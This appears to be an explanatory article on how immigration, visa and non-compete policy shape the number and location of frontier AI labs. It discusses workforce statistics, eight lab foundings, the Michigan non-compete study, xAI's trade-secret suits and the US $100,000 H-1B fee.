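# Talent and immigration policy and the number of frontier AI labs

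## Why the number of frontier labs may depend on who can work where

Talent and immigration policy is the set of rules a state uses to decide who may enter to study or work, who may leave, who may see sensitive work, and on what terms people may change employers. In artificial intelligence (AI), these rules affect a small and mobile workforce. Many of the researchers who build the most capable models live outside the country where they grew up, and new developers of such models often begin when a few researchers leave an existing one. A state that turns those researchers away, or stops them from leaving, may therefore affect whether a new developer appears and in which country.

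Governments mostly adopt rules about who can work where to protect wages, keep secrets, or get ahead of a rival state. Any change in the number of developers is usually a side effect.

### What counts as a frontier lab

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains its own general-purpose AI models at or near the best current capability. Counts of such labs differ, mostly because people interpret "its own" and "near" differently.

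The idea of an independent lineage clarifies what "its own" means. A lineage is a series of models that one developer trains from its own base model, the large network produced by the first and most expensive stage of training. Some developers release open models, which anyone can download. Another firm can then fine-tune one, which means training it a little further on examples of its own, and sell the result under a new name. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), two analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that many US start-ups now build on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and on Qwen, from Alibaba. Those start-ups add no lineage and are not frontier labs. Counting them would sharply raise the US total without adding any organisation able to train a comparable model from scratch.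 A flaw in Kimi's base model could also pass into every product built on it, whereas two labs with separate lineages would share a flaw only if each made the same mistake.

Mergers and secrecy also make frontier labs harder to count. Observer's *12 Immigrant Founders Driving America's A.I. Boom* (2026) notes that Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now part of the rocket company SpaceX. A list of AI companies might therefore drop xAI, even though its line of models continues. The same article describes Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded with two partners in 2024. The company is valued at $32 billion and has no near-term consumer product. It is safest to list it as a candidate, because outsiders have too little to test to tell how close its models are to the frontier.

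Moonshot is a harder case because its models exist and perform well. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (2026) observe in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* that Chinese open models tend to follow each leading US release closely. Moonshot would therefore count as a frontier lab under a rule that allows a short lag behind the best current model, but not under one that requires parity. Either rule can work if the analyst applies the same one before and after the policy under study.

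A new frontier lab needs a small group of experienced researchers to move and form its founding team. Because this group is small, a rule on who can work where could change the number of labs in a country while barely changing the size of its workforce.

### Why the count matters for safety

Misaligned AI means systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. More labs can raise the risk of it through racing, since a lab that holds a model back for further tests loses customers to its rivals, and each extra rival makes it more likely that some lab will go ahead without those tests. The risk can also rise without racing. If each of *n* labs has the same chance *p* of releasing a dangerously misaligned system in a given year, and the labs fail independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an illustrative *p* of 2 per cent, five labs give about 10 per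 cent and ten labs about 18 per cent. Real labs copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff, so their failures would probably cluster, and the total risk would then rise more slowly than the formula implies. Racing has the opposite effect, because it makes *p* grow with *n*.

Having fewer labs carries a different risk. If there is only one frontier lab, nobody else has a comparable model on which to repeat its experiments, so errors in its safety tests can go unnoticed for longer. Nobody else has a system strong enough to help contain the lab's model if it goes wrong, and a government that loses trust in the lab has no alternative. Rivals provide these checks only to the extent that their models differ, so the number of separate model lineages matters more here than the number of companies. These considerations don't establish an ideal number of labs, but they imply that a policy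 that moves a lab from one country to another leaves the risks that depend on that number roughly unchanged, though it may intensify or ease the race between governments.

### Know-how that people carry

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have but that papers and code do not fully convey. To train a large model, a team has to choose a mix of data and hundreds of settings, watch a run that may last for months, and decide whether a strange reading is noise or a reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint. Published papers mostly describe what worked, but the people who trained the model also remember what failed and roughly why.

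Hiring a researcher can give a lab what theft may not. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model and fine-tune it, but it will soon be outdated. Training its successor requires people who can make the many decisions involved. For that purpose, stolen documents fall somewhere between weights and a researcher. Metz and Tan report in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) that a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details about the design of its technology. Such details can help a rival avoid some approaches that don't work, but someone still has to judge which details apply to a different model on different chips.

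The direct evidence for this is thin. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, says returning scientists bring tacit knowledge with them, such as a sense of which research questions are useful. This is an informed opinion about scientists in general, and she offers no measurement.

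In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution (2026) traced the careers of the 356 researchers who wrote the Chinese developer DeepSeek's seven main papers. The 80 who had held a US affiliation at some point were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations, and most of them now work in China. Johnston and Zegart infer that these researchers brought American methods home. Citations measure standing, though, and people good enough to win a place abroad might have been the most cited anyway.

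The same data are also evidence against a strong version of the claim. Of the 271 authors whose affiliations are known, 145 had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions, including ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* overstates this when it says that a team "entirely educated in China" built DeepSeek's January 2025 model, since Johnston and Zegart found authors who had trained in the United States. Still, a lab can evidently develop much of its expertise domestically. Hiring experienced people from abroad probably saves it time, and if so, a state that blocks their move delays a rival lab more often than it prevents one.

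### Who the researchers are, and who counted them

Frontier labs do not publish how many of their staff come from abroad, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* acknowledges. Analysts therefore count people who appear in public sources, such as researchers who publish conference papers. Most of the statistics classify people by the country of their first degree, because a CV shows it, while visa and export rules depend on citizenship and legal status, so the two can classify the same person differently. Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership* gives the example of Ricky Wang, a member of the core team behind OpenAI's video model Sora, who grew up in China but studied at Berkeley as an undergraduate and is therefore counted as American.

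The best-known series began at MacroPolo, a Paulson Institute think tank that closed in 2025. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) follows authors at NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the team looked up every author in random samples of papers, 675 people for 2019 and 867 for 2022, with a margin of error of 7 per cent. Authors with a Chinese first degree rose from 29 to 47 per cent of the sample. Among authors at US institutions, their share rose from 27 to 38 per cent, a point above the share with an American first degree, according to VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI*. At one point in its own summary, MacroPolo mistakenly calls researchers who work abroad "foreign nationals", although the team had recorded their degrees and not their passports.

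Ma and Yang took over the series and expanded it to more than 10,000 authors at NeurIPS 2025, about 40 per cent of the total. They found that 41 per cent worked in China, up from 27 per cent in 2022, and 34 per cent in the United States, down from 46 per cent. Of these researchers, 57 per cent took their first degree in China and 13 per cent in the United States. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that only 34 per cent of the roughly 3,500 authors working in the United States took their first degree there, while 97 per cent of the 4,100 working in China took theirs in China.

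Small changes in these series deserve little weight. Sheehan and Zhuang, citing MacroPolo, put the US share of the 2022 authors at 42 per cent, while Ma and Yang put it at 46, probably because Ma and Yang used 3,153 authors for that year, the number Hindustan Times gives, instead of the original 867. They also depend on authors who keep structured profiles of their education and jobs. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same 2025 conference. La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA* reports the result that about 35 per cent of authors at US institutions had a Chinese first degree, and about as many had an American one. That is slightly below MacroPolo's 38 per cent for 2022, yet Ma and Yang report a rise of four points over the same years. It is therefore unclear whether US institutions rely on Chinese graduates more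 than they did, but these graduates make up about a third of the top authors there.

The share of authors with a Chinese first degree who work in China also rose, from 57 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025. Ma and Yang think the likely causes are a booming domestic industry and tighter US visa rules, but they cannot separate the two with their data. The data also show little about the newest restrictions because many of these authors chose where to study or work years earlier, as experts caution in EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives*.

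Another figure comes from *Voices of Innovation*, a brief by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which reports that 70 per cent of leading US researchers are foreign-born or foreign-educated. CSET's analysts combined the 100 most-published, the 100 most-cited and the 100 highest-ranked US-affiliated authors by h-index (a measure that combines output and citations) for 2010 to 2021, which left 217 people after merging. The 70 per cent includes anyone who was born, attended high school or earned any degree abroad, so an American with an Oxford doctorate would count. About 74 per cent of the 217 held university posts while publishing, and most were late in their careers or retired, so they are a poor guide to the staff of a frontier lab today. For younger people, the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) gives figures by citizenship, and reports that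 non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates awarded by US institutions.

Sheehan and Zhuang followed up on the 100 people in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at US-headquartered institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked in companies and 40 were professors. CSET found that 87 percent of the foreign-born or foreign-educated leaders in its own sample still had a US affiliation in September 2022. Sheehan and Zhuang's result shows strong retention through years of visa trouble and espionage cases, but it covers only people who had arrived by 2019 and therefore leaves out students who never came.

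Two samples give some indication of where lab staff come from. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who were joining. A memo cited by Metz and Tan shows that all 11 were immigrants and seven (64 per cent) were born in China. The Economist looked up 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 per cent held at least one degree from a Chinese institution, though the list included marketing, design and leadership staff. The two percentages are compatible because the first describes a handful of star hires and the second a long credits list.

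Press accounts often mix these measures. For example, EdexLive reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the United States, one moved the other way to China, which sounds like a count of returnees. But Ma and Yang compare researchers in the United States whose first degrees are from China with researchers in China whose first degrees are from the United States.

The figures on a page titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, "Version 3.0", should carry no weight. The page appeared on MacroPolo's archive site after MacroPolo had announced that it would publish nothing more there. It puts 72 per cent of China-educated researchers in the United States and 11 per cent in China, close to the reverse of Ma and Yang's finding. Several of its numbers match older ones that meant something else. In MacroPolo's 2019 data, 11 per cent was the share of *all* authors who worked in China. The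 page also gives China's share of the world's top researchers as 38 per cent, which was the 2022 share within US institutions. The Indian Express' *AI race is a talent race, says expert* repeated the page's figures as MacroPolo's latest, and Just Security used two of them in its argument about vetting.

The number of labs depends more on founders than on average retention. A 2020 count by CSET found that 66 per cent of the most promising US AI start-ups had at least one immigrant founder, though few of those start-ups resembled a frontier lab. In Sheehan and Zhuang's group, three of the 87 who stayed founded start-ups in the United States, and two of the ten who returned founded start-ups in China. One of those two, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. Five founders are too few to estimate a rate. Still, one departure from this group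 of a hundred led to a lab that may belong in the world count, which the retention figure of 87 does not show.

### What a state can do, and what may change

States have five means of changing where such people work:

- They can price or refuse entry. The United States now charges $100,000 for some H-1B visas, its main temporary work visa for graduates in specialised jobs. It has also for years denied visas to some Chinese graduate students and researchers whose institutions have ties to China's programme of military-civil fusion, as the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) describes.
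- They can let people in and limit their access to the work. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home state, a "deemed export". A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen, a permanent resident nor a protected refugee or asylee.
- They can limit exit. China has adopted rules under which it may keep citizens who breach export controls from leaving for months or years, if their acts threaten industrial or technological security, InfoCom reports.
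- They can recruit. In the past two years China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants to foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).
- They can set the law on changing employers, above all by enforcing or voiding non-compete clauses, the contract terms that bar an employee from joining or founding a competitor for a set time. This works on citizens and foreigners alike, and it bears directly on founding teams.

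Any of these may change the number of labs, their location, their speed or their staffing, and these effects are easy to confuse, as Yang's return shows. If he had stayed and founded the same company in California, the world would have the same number of labs, but one would be in a different place. If he had stayed and taken a job at Google, there might be one lab fewer. But if somebody else in Beijing would then have built a similar lab two years later, his return gave China that kind of lab sooner without changing the long-run number. Nobody can observe these alternatives, so a claim that a policy created or prevented a lab needs a comparison with earlier years or with people the policy did not affect.

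Staffing is the easiest of the four to measure, and most of the workforce figures describe it. It can change a lot while the other three stay the same. In June 2026, a US licensing order led Anthropic to cut off its foreign employees from two of its models for 18 days. The number and location of labs did not change, but some of the company's researchers could not use its best models, which may have slowed its work.

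## How researchers who leave one lab found another

Several of today's frontier labs began when a small team resigned from an older lab. Each team raised enough money to buy or rent computing power, trained its own base model and tried to catch up with its former employer.

Researchers leave labs much more often than they found new ones. In a single week in June 2026, Google DeepMind lost two of its researchers to existing labs, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers also joined Anthropic. Staff told Nolan that richer rivals were poaching people and that engineers wanted shares in labs that were about to go public.

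In August Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left too and started a company, Discovery Loop. Kumar (2026), in *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup*, describes it as an attempt to speed up scientific research with advanced AI. It raised $1.2 billion in its seed round, a start-up's first large sale of shares, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean’s AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026).

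### Eight foundings compared

In the table below, a competitive model is one that roughly matched the leading models on public tests when it came out. The dates are approximate because labs often publish their own test results and choose which tests to show.

| Lab | Founders and previous employer | Born; trained | First funding | Time to a competitive model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (San Francisco, early 2021) | Dario and Daniela Amodei and colleagues; OpenAI | Mostly US, Jack Clark in the UK; mostly US | $124m, May 2021 | About 3 years (Claude 3, March 2024) | Frontier lab |
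| Mistral (Paris, April 2023) | Arthur Mensch; DeepMind. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix; Meta | France; mainly France | €105m, June 2023 | About 10 months to a near-frontier model (Mistral Large, February 2024) | Own lineage, behind the leaders |
| xAI (California, March 2023) | Elon Musk and 11 others; mainly Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft | Several countries, Musk in South Africa; North America and Europe | About $135m, disclosed December 2023 | About 2 years (Grok 3, February 2025) | Frontier lab, now part of SpaceX |
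| Moonshot (Beijing, March 2023) | Yang Zhilin and partners; his earlier start-up, Recurrent AI | Yang: China; China and US | Over $1bn in its first very large round, February 2024 | A little over 2 years (Kimi K2, July 2025) | Frontier lab if the rule allows a short lag |
| Safe Superintelligence (Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, June 2024) | Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy; OpenAI. Daniel Gross; investor | Sutskever: Soviet Union; Canada | $1bn, September 2024 | Nothing for outsiders to test | Candidate |
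| Thinking Machines (San Francisco, February 2025) | Mira Murati and colleagues; OpenAI | Murati: Albania; US | $2bn, July 2025 | None by the end of 2025 | Candidate; its first product fine-tuned other developers' open models |
| AMI Labs (Paris, around the start of 2026) | Yann LeCun and partners; Meta | LeCun: France; France | About $1bn, March 2026 | Too early | Candidate, pursuing a different kind of model |
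| Discovery Loop (US, August 2026) | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat and two others; Google | Dean: US; US | $1.2bn, December 2026 | Too early | Candidate |

**Anthropic.** Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI while it built GPT-3, the 2020 model that showed how much language models improve with size. He left at the end of that year after disagreements over the company's direction, including how it should weigh safety against commercial growth. His sister Daniela, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish also left. Brown was first author on the GPT-3 paper, and Kaplan and McCandlish had helped work out scaling laws, the formulas that predict how a model improves with more data, parameters and computing power. Few people had comparable experience of training such a model.

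Anthropic announced $124 million in funding in May 2021 and another $580 million a year later. By the summer of 2022 it had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, but it delayed the release, partly because it worried about starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Claude went on sale in March 2023. Claude 3, released a year later, beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the tests that Anthropic published. By then Amazon and Google had promised the company a combined total of up to $6 billion. The founding team built a good model within about 18 months, but it needed more time and much more money to catch up with OpenAI, its former employer.

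**Mistral.** Lample and Lacroix worked at Meta's research lab in Paris, where they helped build LLaMA, an influential model that Meta shared with researchers in February 2023. Mensch worked at DeepMind's Paris office and had co-written a 2022 paper on how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training data. The three founded Mistral in April 2023 and raised €105 million within about two months, before they had a product. In September they released a small open model that, in their own tests, outperformed a Meta model almost twice its size. In February 2024 they released Mistral Large, which ranked second to GPT-4 in the company's tests among models available through an API.

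Mistral seems to have moved much faster than Anthropic, but Meta and others had already published much of the method, and Mistral only came close to GPT-4, which was nearly a year old by then. Mistral has kept training its own models since, and although it has mostly trailed the leaders, it still adds an independent line of models.

None of the founders had to move to another country when they founded Anthropic and Mistral. Anthropic's founders already lived in or near San Francisco. Mistral's were French, had trained mainly in France, and worked in Paris for American and British labs. Visa rules could not have stopped Mistral's founders from learning how to train large models, because their employers had brought that work to Paris. A country that wants to keep this knowledge at home would have to restrict where its companies open research offices, as well as whom it admits.

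### Which of them reached the frontier

Anthropic and xAI have clearly reached the frontier. Nolan reports that an August 2026 ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis placed models from both ahead of the best model Google had then released. OpenAI, Meta and "one or two" Chinese labs were also ahead of Google. About half of xAI's original team of 12 had left by February 2026, so a lab can outlast much of the team that started it. This limits what a government can achieve by blocking founders once a lab is running.

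Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines raised far more at the start than Anthropic did, yet neither has shown outsiders a frontier model of its own. Two of Thinking Machines' founders went back to OpenAI in January 2026. It is too early to call either company a failure, since Anthropic needed about three years to produce a frontier model. But a large first round mostly shows that investors trust the founders' records, so counting every billion-dollar start-up as a frontier lab would overstate the total. AMI Labs might succeed and still not fit the definition of a frontier lab, because LeCun doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence and is working on systems that learn to predict the physical world.

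Moonshot shows the clearest link between a founder's migration and a lab's location. Yang returned to China after his American doctorate and had worked with Google researchers. *Jeff Dean 创业路演 PPT，惊现 34 位创始人，谷歌系人才占领半壁江山*, a report on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, notes that Dean's fundraising presentation for Discovery Loop listed 34 founders and put Yang among those with ties to Google. The list shows how widely Google's alumni have spread, but Dean made it to attract investors and had no reason to include alumni whose companies failed. Time abroad is not essential, since most of DeepSeek's known authors had spent their careers in China.

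Founders who immigrated often did so long before they started their labs. Sutskever moved to the United States about a decade before he started Safe Superintelligence, and Musk about three decades before xAI. A change in student visas this year would therefore mainly affect the founders of the 2030s, while a change in the rules for experienced workers could affect a new lab's first recruits immediately.

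### What the counts of immigrant founders can show

*Most of America's Top AI Companies Were Founded by Immigrants* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank that favours more skilled immigration, is the source of the most cited recent figure. Of the 42 US-based companies in the 2025 "AI 50", *Forbes*'s list of promising private AI companies, 25 (60 per cent) had at least one immigrant founder. India was the most common country of origin, with nine founders, followed by China with eight and France with three. The share was 65 per cent in an analysis of the 2023 list and 66 per cent in CSET's analysis of the 2019 list, so it has been fairly stable.

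CSET's *Most of America's Most Promising AI Startups Have Immigrant Founders* found that two-thirds of the companies in its sample had at least one immigrant founder, although only 53 of the 125 founders, or 42 per cent, were immigrants. Chance would produce a gap of this kind. The average company had 2.5 founders, and if each had a 42 per cent chance of being an immigrant, around seven companies in ten would have at least one. Anthropic counts as an immigrant-founded company because Jack Clark was born in Britain, although most of its founders were born in the United States.

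These counts therefore do not show that 25 companies would be missing without immigration. Some would probably exist with a different co-founder. In other cases, the immigrant might have founded a similar company in London or Bangalore. To estimate the loss, an analyst would need data on what people did after narrowly failing to get a visa, which a list of successful companies does not contain.

CSET estimates that 72 per cent of the immigrant founders in its sample first came to the United States on student visas, and that the others came for work. If that is right, immigration rules for students and for their first jobs after study affect more future founders than rules written for entrepreneurs do.

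### The right to leave an employer

A non-compete clause can keep a citizen out of a particular job, just as a visa refusal can keep out a foreigner. Marx and Fleming, in *Non-compete Agreements*, explain why employers want these clauses even when staff have already signed confidentiality agreements. A company can rarely tell whether a former employee is passing on secrets, but it can easily find out where that person works. The clauses usually last one or two years. They stop rivals from using the person's skill as well as the secrets, so a rival may have to pay for the person's release. Nortel, a telecoms company, once paid Motorola $11 million to release an executive it wanted to hire as CEO.

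California does not enforce non-compete clauses. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids almost any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, and the state's courts have stopped companies from avoiding the rule by choosing another state's law. OpenAI therefore could not have used a non-compete to stop the Amodeis from opening a rival lab in the same city. A foreign colleague on an H-1B had the same right to resign, but that visa ties its holder to a sponsoring employer, so founding a company would have required a new petition or a different visa.

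The United States nearly adopted a similar rule nationwide. In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, issued a ban on almost all non-competes and predicted that it would lead to 8,500 more new businesses a year. A federal judge in Texas struck the ban down that August, before it took effect, ruling that the agency lacked the power to issue it. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025 and now challenges individual employers' non-competes. The ban would have changed little for OpenAI or Anthropic, because California already bans non-competes, but it would have changed more for labs and research offices elsewhere.

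### What happened when Michigan began to enforce non-competes

Michigan offers a better test of what non-competes do than California, where the effects of banning them are hard to separate from those of venture capital, strong universities and a culture of changing jobs. Michigan had banned the clauses since 1905, and in March 1985 its legislature repealed the ban, apparently by accident, as part of a wider reform of competition law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found no mention of non-competes in more than 20 pages of legislative analysis, and a lawyer who practised there at the time told them, "We backed our way into it."

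The researchers used patents to follow 98,468 inventors who had patented before the change, either in Michigan or in one of ten states that did not enforce non-competes before or after it. They counted an inventor as having changed employers when the inventor's next patent belonged to a different company. They compared how much the rate of moves changed in Michigan with how much it changed in the other states, a method called difference-in-differences. Anything that affected all the states alike, such as a national recession, should largely cancel out. They also adjusted for booms and slumps in Michigan's car industry.

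Their model multiplies a baseline rate of job changes by *e* raised to the sum of the effects. The coefficient for Michigan after the repeal was about −0.22, which means that inventors outside the car industry changed employers 19.8 per cent less often than they would have if Michigan had followed the same trend as the other states. For inventors one standard deviation more specialised than average, the rate was a further 12.4 per cent lower, a combined reduction of about 30 per cent. People who know how to train frontier models are highly specialised and can use that skill at few companies that don't compete with their employer, so the effect on them may be closer to 30 per cent.

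Mobility in Michigan levelled off after the repeal while it kept rising elsewhere, so the decline was only relative. Patent data also miss moves by people who patent rarely, and do not show whether someone resigned or lost the job. The 19.8 per cent figure comes from the working paper. The abstract of the published version, *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), confirms the direction of the effect but does not give its size.

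Fewer job changes do not necessarily mean fewer new companies. There is less evidence on start-ups, but most of it suggests that non-competes reduce them too. Marx and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Toby Stuart and Olav Sorenson, which found that after biotech companies went public or were sold, proportionally more new biotech firms appeared in states that did not enforce non-competes. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei compared many changes in state law and found that stricter enforcement led companies to spend more on research, but reduced patents, inventors' moves and the formation of new businesses. The extra spending supports the main argument for non-competes, that employers invest more when staff cannot take the results to a rival, but in their data the loss of new ideas outweighed the extra spending.

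In *Innovation through Labor Mobility*, Reinmuth and Rockall (2024) also found that patenting fell, by 13 per cent after an average-sized tightening of non-compete law, but the fall came mainly from established firms, not new ones. This weakens the case that non-competes reduce innovation chiefly by stopping start-ups.

Some people held back by non-competes leave the state. *Regional disadvantage* (Marx, Singh and Fleming, 2015) found that enforcement drives away the most productive and collaborative inventors, according to CBS News's summary. Others change fields. Technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industry after 1985, and those who did earned less, according to *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016). These findings suggest that a state that enforces non-competes may lose an AI founding team to California, where the team would still start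 its lab.

None of these studies covers companies that raise a billion dollars before they have a product. A founding team with that much money can wait out a one-year clause or try to buy its way out, so a non-compete probably delays the founding of a frontier lab more often than it prevents it. A year is still a long time in a field where Mistral built a near-frontier model from nothing in ten months.

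### Google DeepMind and the UK's plans for reform

British courts enforce non-competes they consider reasonable. UK law sets no maximum length or salary threshold and does not require employers to pay former staff while a clause applies, according to Mondaq's *Government Announces Plans To Limit Non-competes In New Legislation*. Google DeepMind, the country's best-known AI lab, uses these clauses. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reports that staff on important projects such as Gemini are barred from joining a rival for months, and that some senior researchers face a full year of "garden leave", during which an employee who has resigned is paid but does not work. "That's forever in AI", one former employee said. Google replied that its terms follow market standards and that it applies them selectively, according to Business Today's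 *Amid AI race, Google paying DeepMind staff to do nothing* (2025).

Some researchers have left despite these terms. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, left DeepMind around the start of 2026 to run a new London lab, Ineffable Intelligence, and Jumper went to Anthropic. Nobody outside the company knows how many others stayed or how long those who left had to wait.

British governments have talked about reforming non-compete clauses for a decade without passing a law. Mondaq's *Government Announces Reform To Non-competes In Employment Contracts* (2026) describes a call for evidence in 2016, which ministers shelved, and a promise in 2023 to cap the clauses at three months, which lapsed with the 2024 election. In November 2025 the government asked for views again in the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses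 in employment contracts* (2025), and the competition regulator, the CMA, argued for reform in its response. Founders of several technology start-ups then wrote to the government to complain about non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave.

On 9 October 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation on non-compete clauses. The headline of Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups* (2026) goes further than he did, because the government has not said whether it will ban the clauses or only limit them. The Budget of 28 October added little. According to A&O Shearman's *Budget 2026* (2026), the changes will cover the whole economy, but ministers have not settled on a ban, a cap or a salary threshold, or said whether the law will apply to existing contracts. A detailed position is due in early 2027, after another consultation, according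 to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *No Further Details Of Non-compete Reform Proposals Included In Budget* (2026).

For DeepMind's researchers, much depends on whether the law also covers notice periods. Someone on garden leave is still an employee, so a ban that applied only after employment ends would not release them. Mondaq reports that some employers lengthened their notice periods when the government proposed the three-month cap on non-competes in 2023. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's earlier note, *PM Announces Plans To Restrict The Use Of Non-competes* (2026), suggests that a cap on notice periods may be among the options, since Burnham also promised to address "the wider use of restrictive practices". Without such a cap, the reform might do little for the researchers most able to found a frontier lab.

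### Trade-secret suits over departing staff

California employers cannot stop people from leaving, but they can sue over what those people take with them. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, accusing it of hiring xAI staff to obtain source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. She wrote that the complaint "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports. She let xAI try again, according to Reuters' *Federal judge dismisses xAI trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (2026).

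The second complaint centred on one engineer, Xuechen Li. In June Lin ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets about xAI's Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. She called further attempts "futile" and closed the case for good, as Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. She reasoned that asking a new recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). That distinction leaves room for tacit knowledge to move between labs, because a new employer may ask how an engineer's old team worked, and the engineer can answer in general terms without handing over its code.

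A researcher who changes labs runs a greater risk than the company that hires them. xAI is suing Li separately, and the FBI has investigated whether he stole trade secrets. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit*, points out that if Li stays silent to protect himself in the criminal case, xAI can ask the civil court to draw conclusions from his silence. Lin's rulings did not decide whether Li took anything.

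Other cases have also centered on files. Apple and OpenAI have been in litigation over claims that poached employees took confidential documents to their new jobs, Mint reports. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology to benefit China. A founding team that leaves its former employer's files behind faces much less risk of such cases, though the cost of defending a lawsuit could still deter a team that has not yet raised money.

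## The $100,000 H-1B fee in the United States

In September 2025 President Donald Trump signed a proclamation that required employers to pay $100,000 for some new H-1B visas. Employers had usually paid a few thousand dollars before then. His administration has since proposed two more charges, one on every H-1B that counts towards the annual cap and one on the work permits that foreign students use after they graduate. A rich lab can afford all three charges for a researcher it wants, but they may be too expensive for a small company, or for a student who would otherwise have stayed and founded a lab years later.

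### From student visa to green card

A foreign researcher who trains in the United States usually enters on an F-1 student visa. According to National Law Review's *DHS Proposes Significant New OPT Fees for F-1 Students* (2026), Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets the graduate work in a related job for 12 months after the degree, and graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) can add another 24 months. During that time, an employer can enter the graduate in the annual H-1B lottery, which has 65,000 places and another 20,000 for people with advanced US degrees. Universities and nonprofit research organisations can hire outside this cap. An H-1B normally lasts up to six years. The last step is a green card, or permanent residence, which lets its holder work for any employer.

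The 2025 fee did not apply to most people who had followed this path from the start. According to the American Immigration Council's *USCIS Implements the H-1B Proclamation $100,000 Fee*, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides these petitions, required the payment if the recruit was abroad without a valid H-1B visa or if the employer asked that the recruit collect the visa at a consulate. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery on the H-1B* (2026) notes that USCIS did not require it for a worker who was already in the country lawfully and changed status there. OpenAI would therefore have paid nothing extra to move a new Stanford graduate from OPT to an H-1B, but $100,000 to bring in an equally good researcher from a university in Zurich or Beijing.

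The administration has also tried to tighten the rules for foreign students, so far without success. On 16 November 2026 a federal judge set aside a rule that would have limited most foreign students to four years in the country, according to Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026). Many doctorates take longer than that, so those students would have had to apply for more time. The next day another judge suspended guidance that barred students from taking elective internships for credit, which are one way doctoral students can work at a lab before graduating.

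### The fee in court

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, challenged the fee in court and lost. In December 2025, Judge Beryl Howell in Washington, D.C., ruled that Congress had given the president broad enough power over the entry of foreigners to impose the fee. The Chamber appealed.

On 8 June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston reached the opposite conclusion in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). He ruled that the payment was a tax that Congress had never authorised the president to impose (Munis, *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee*, 2026). His order vacated the agencies' policy for collecting it.

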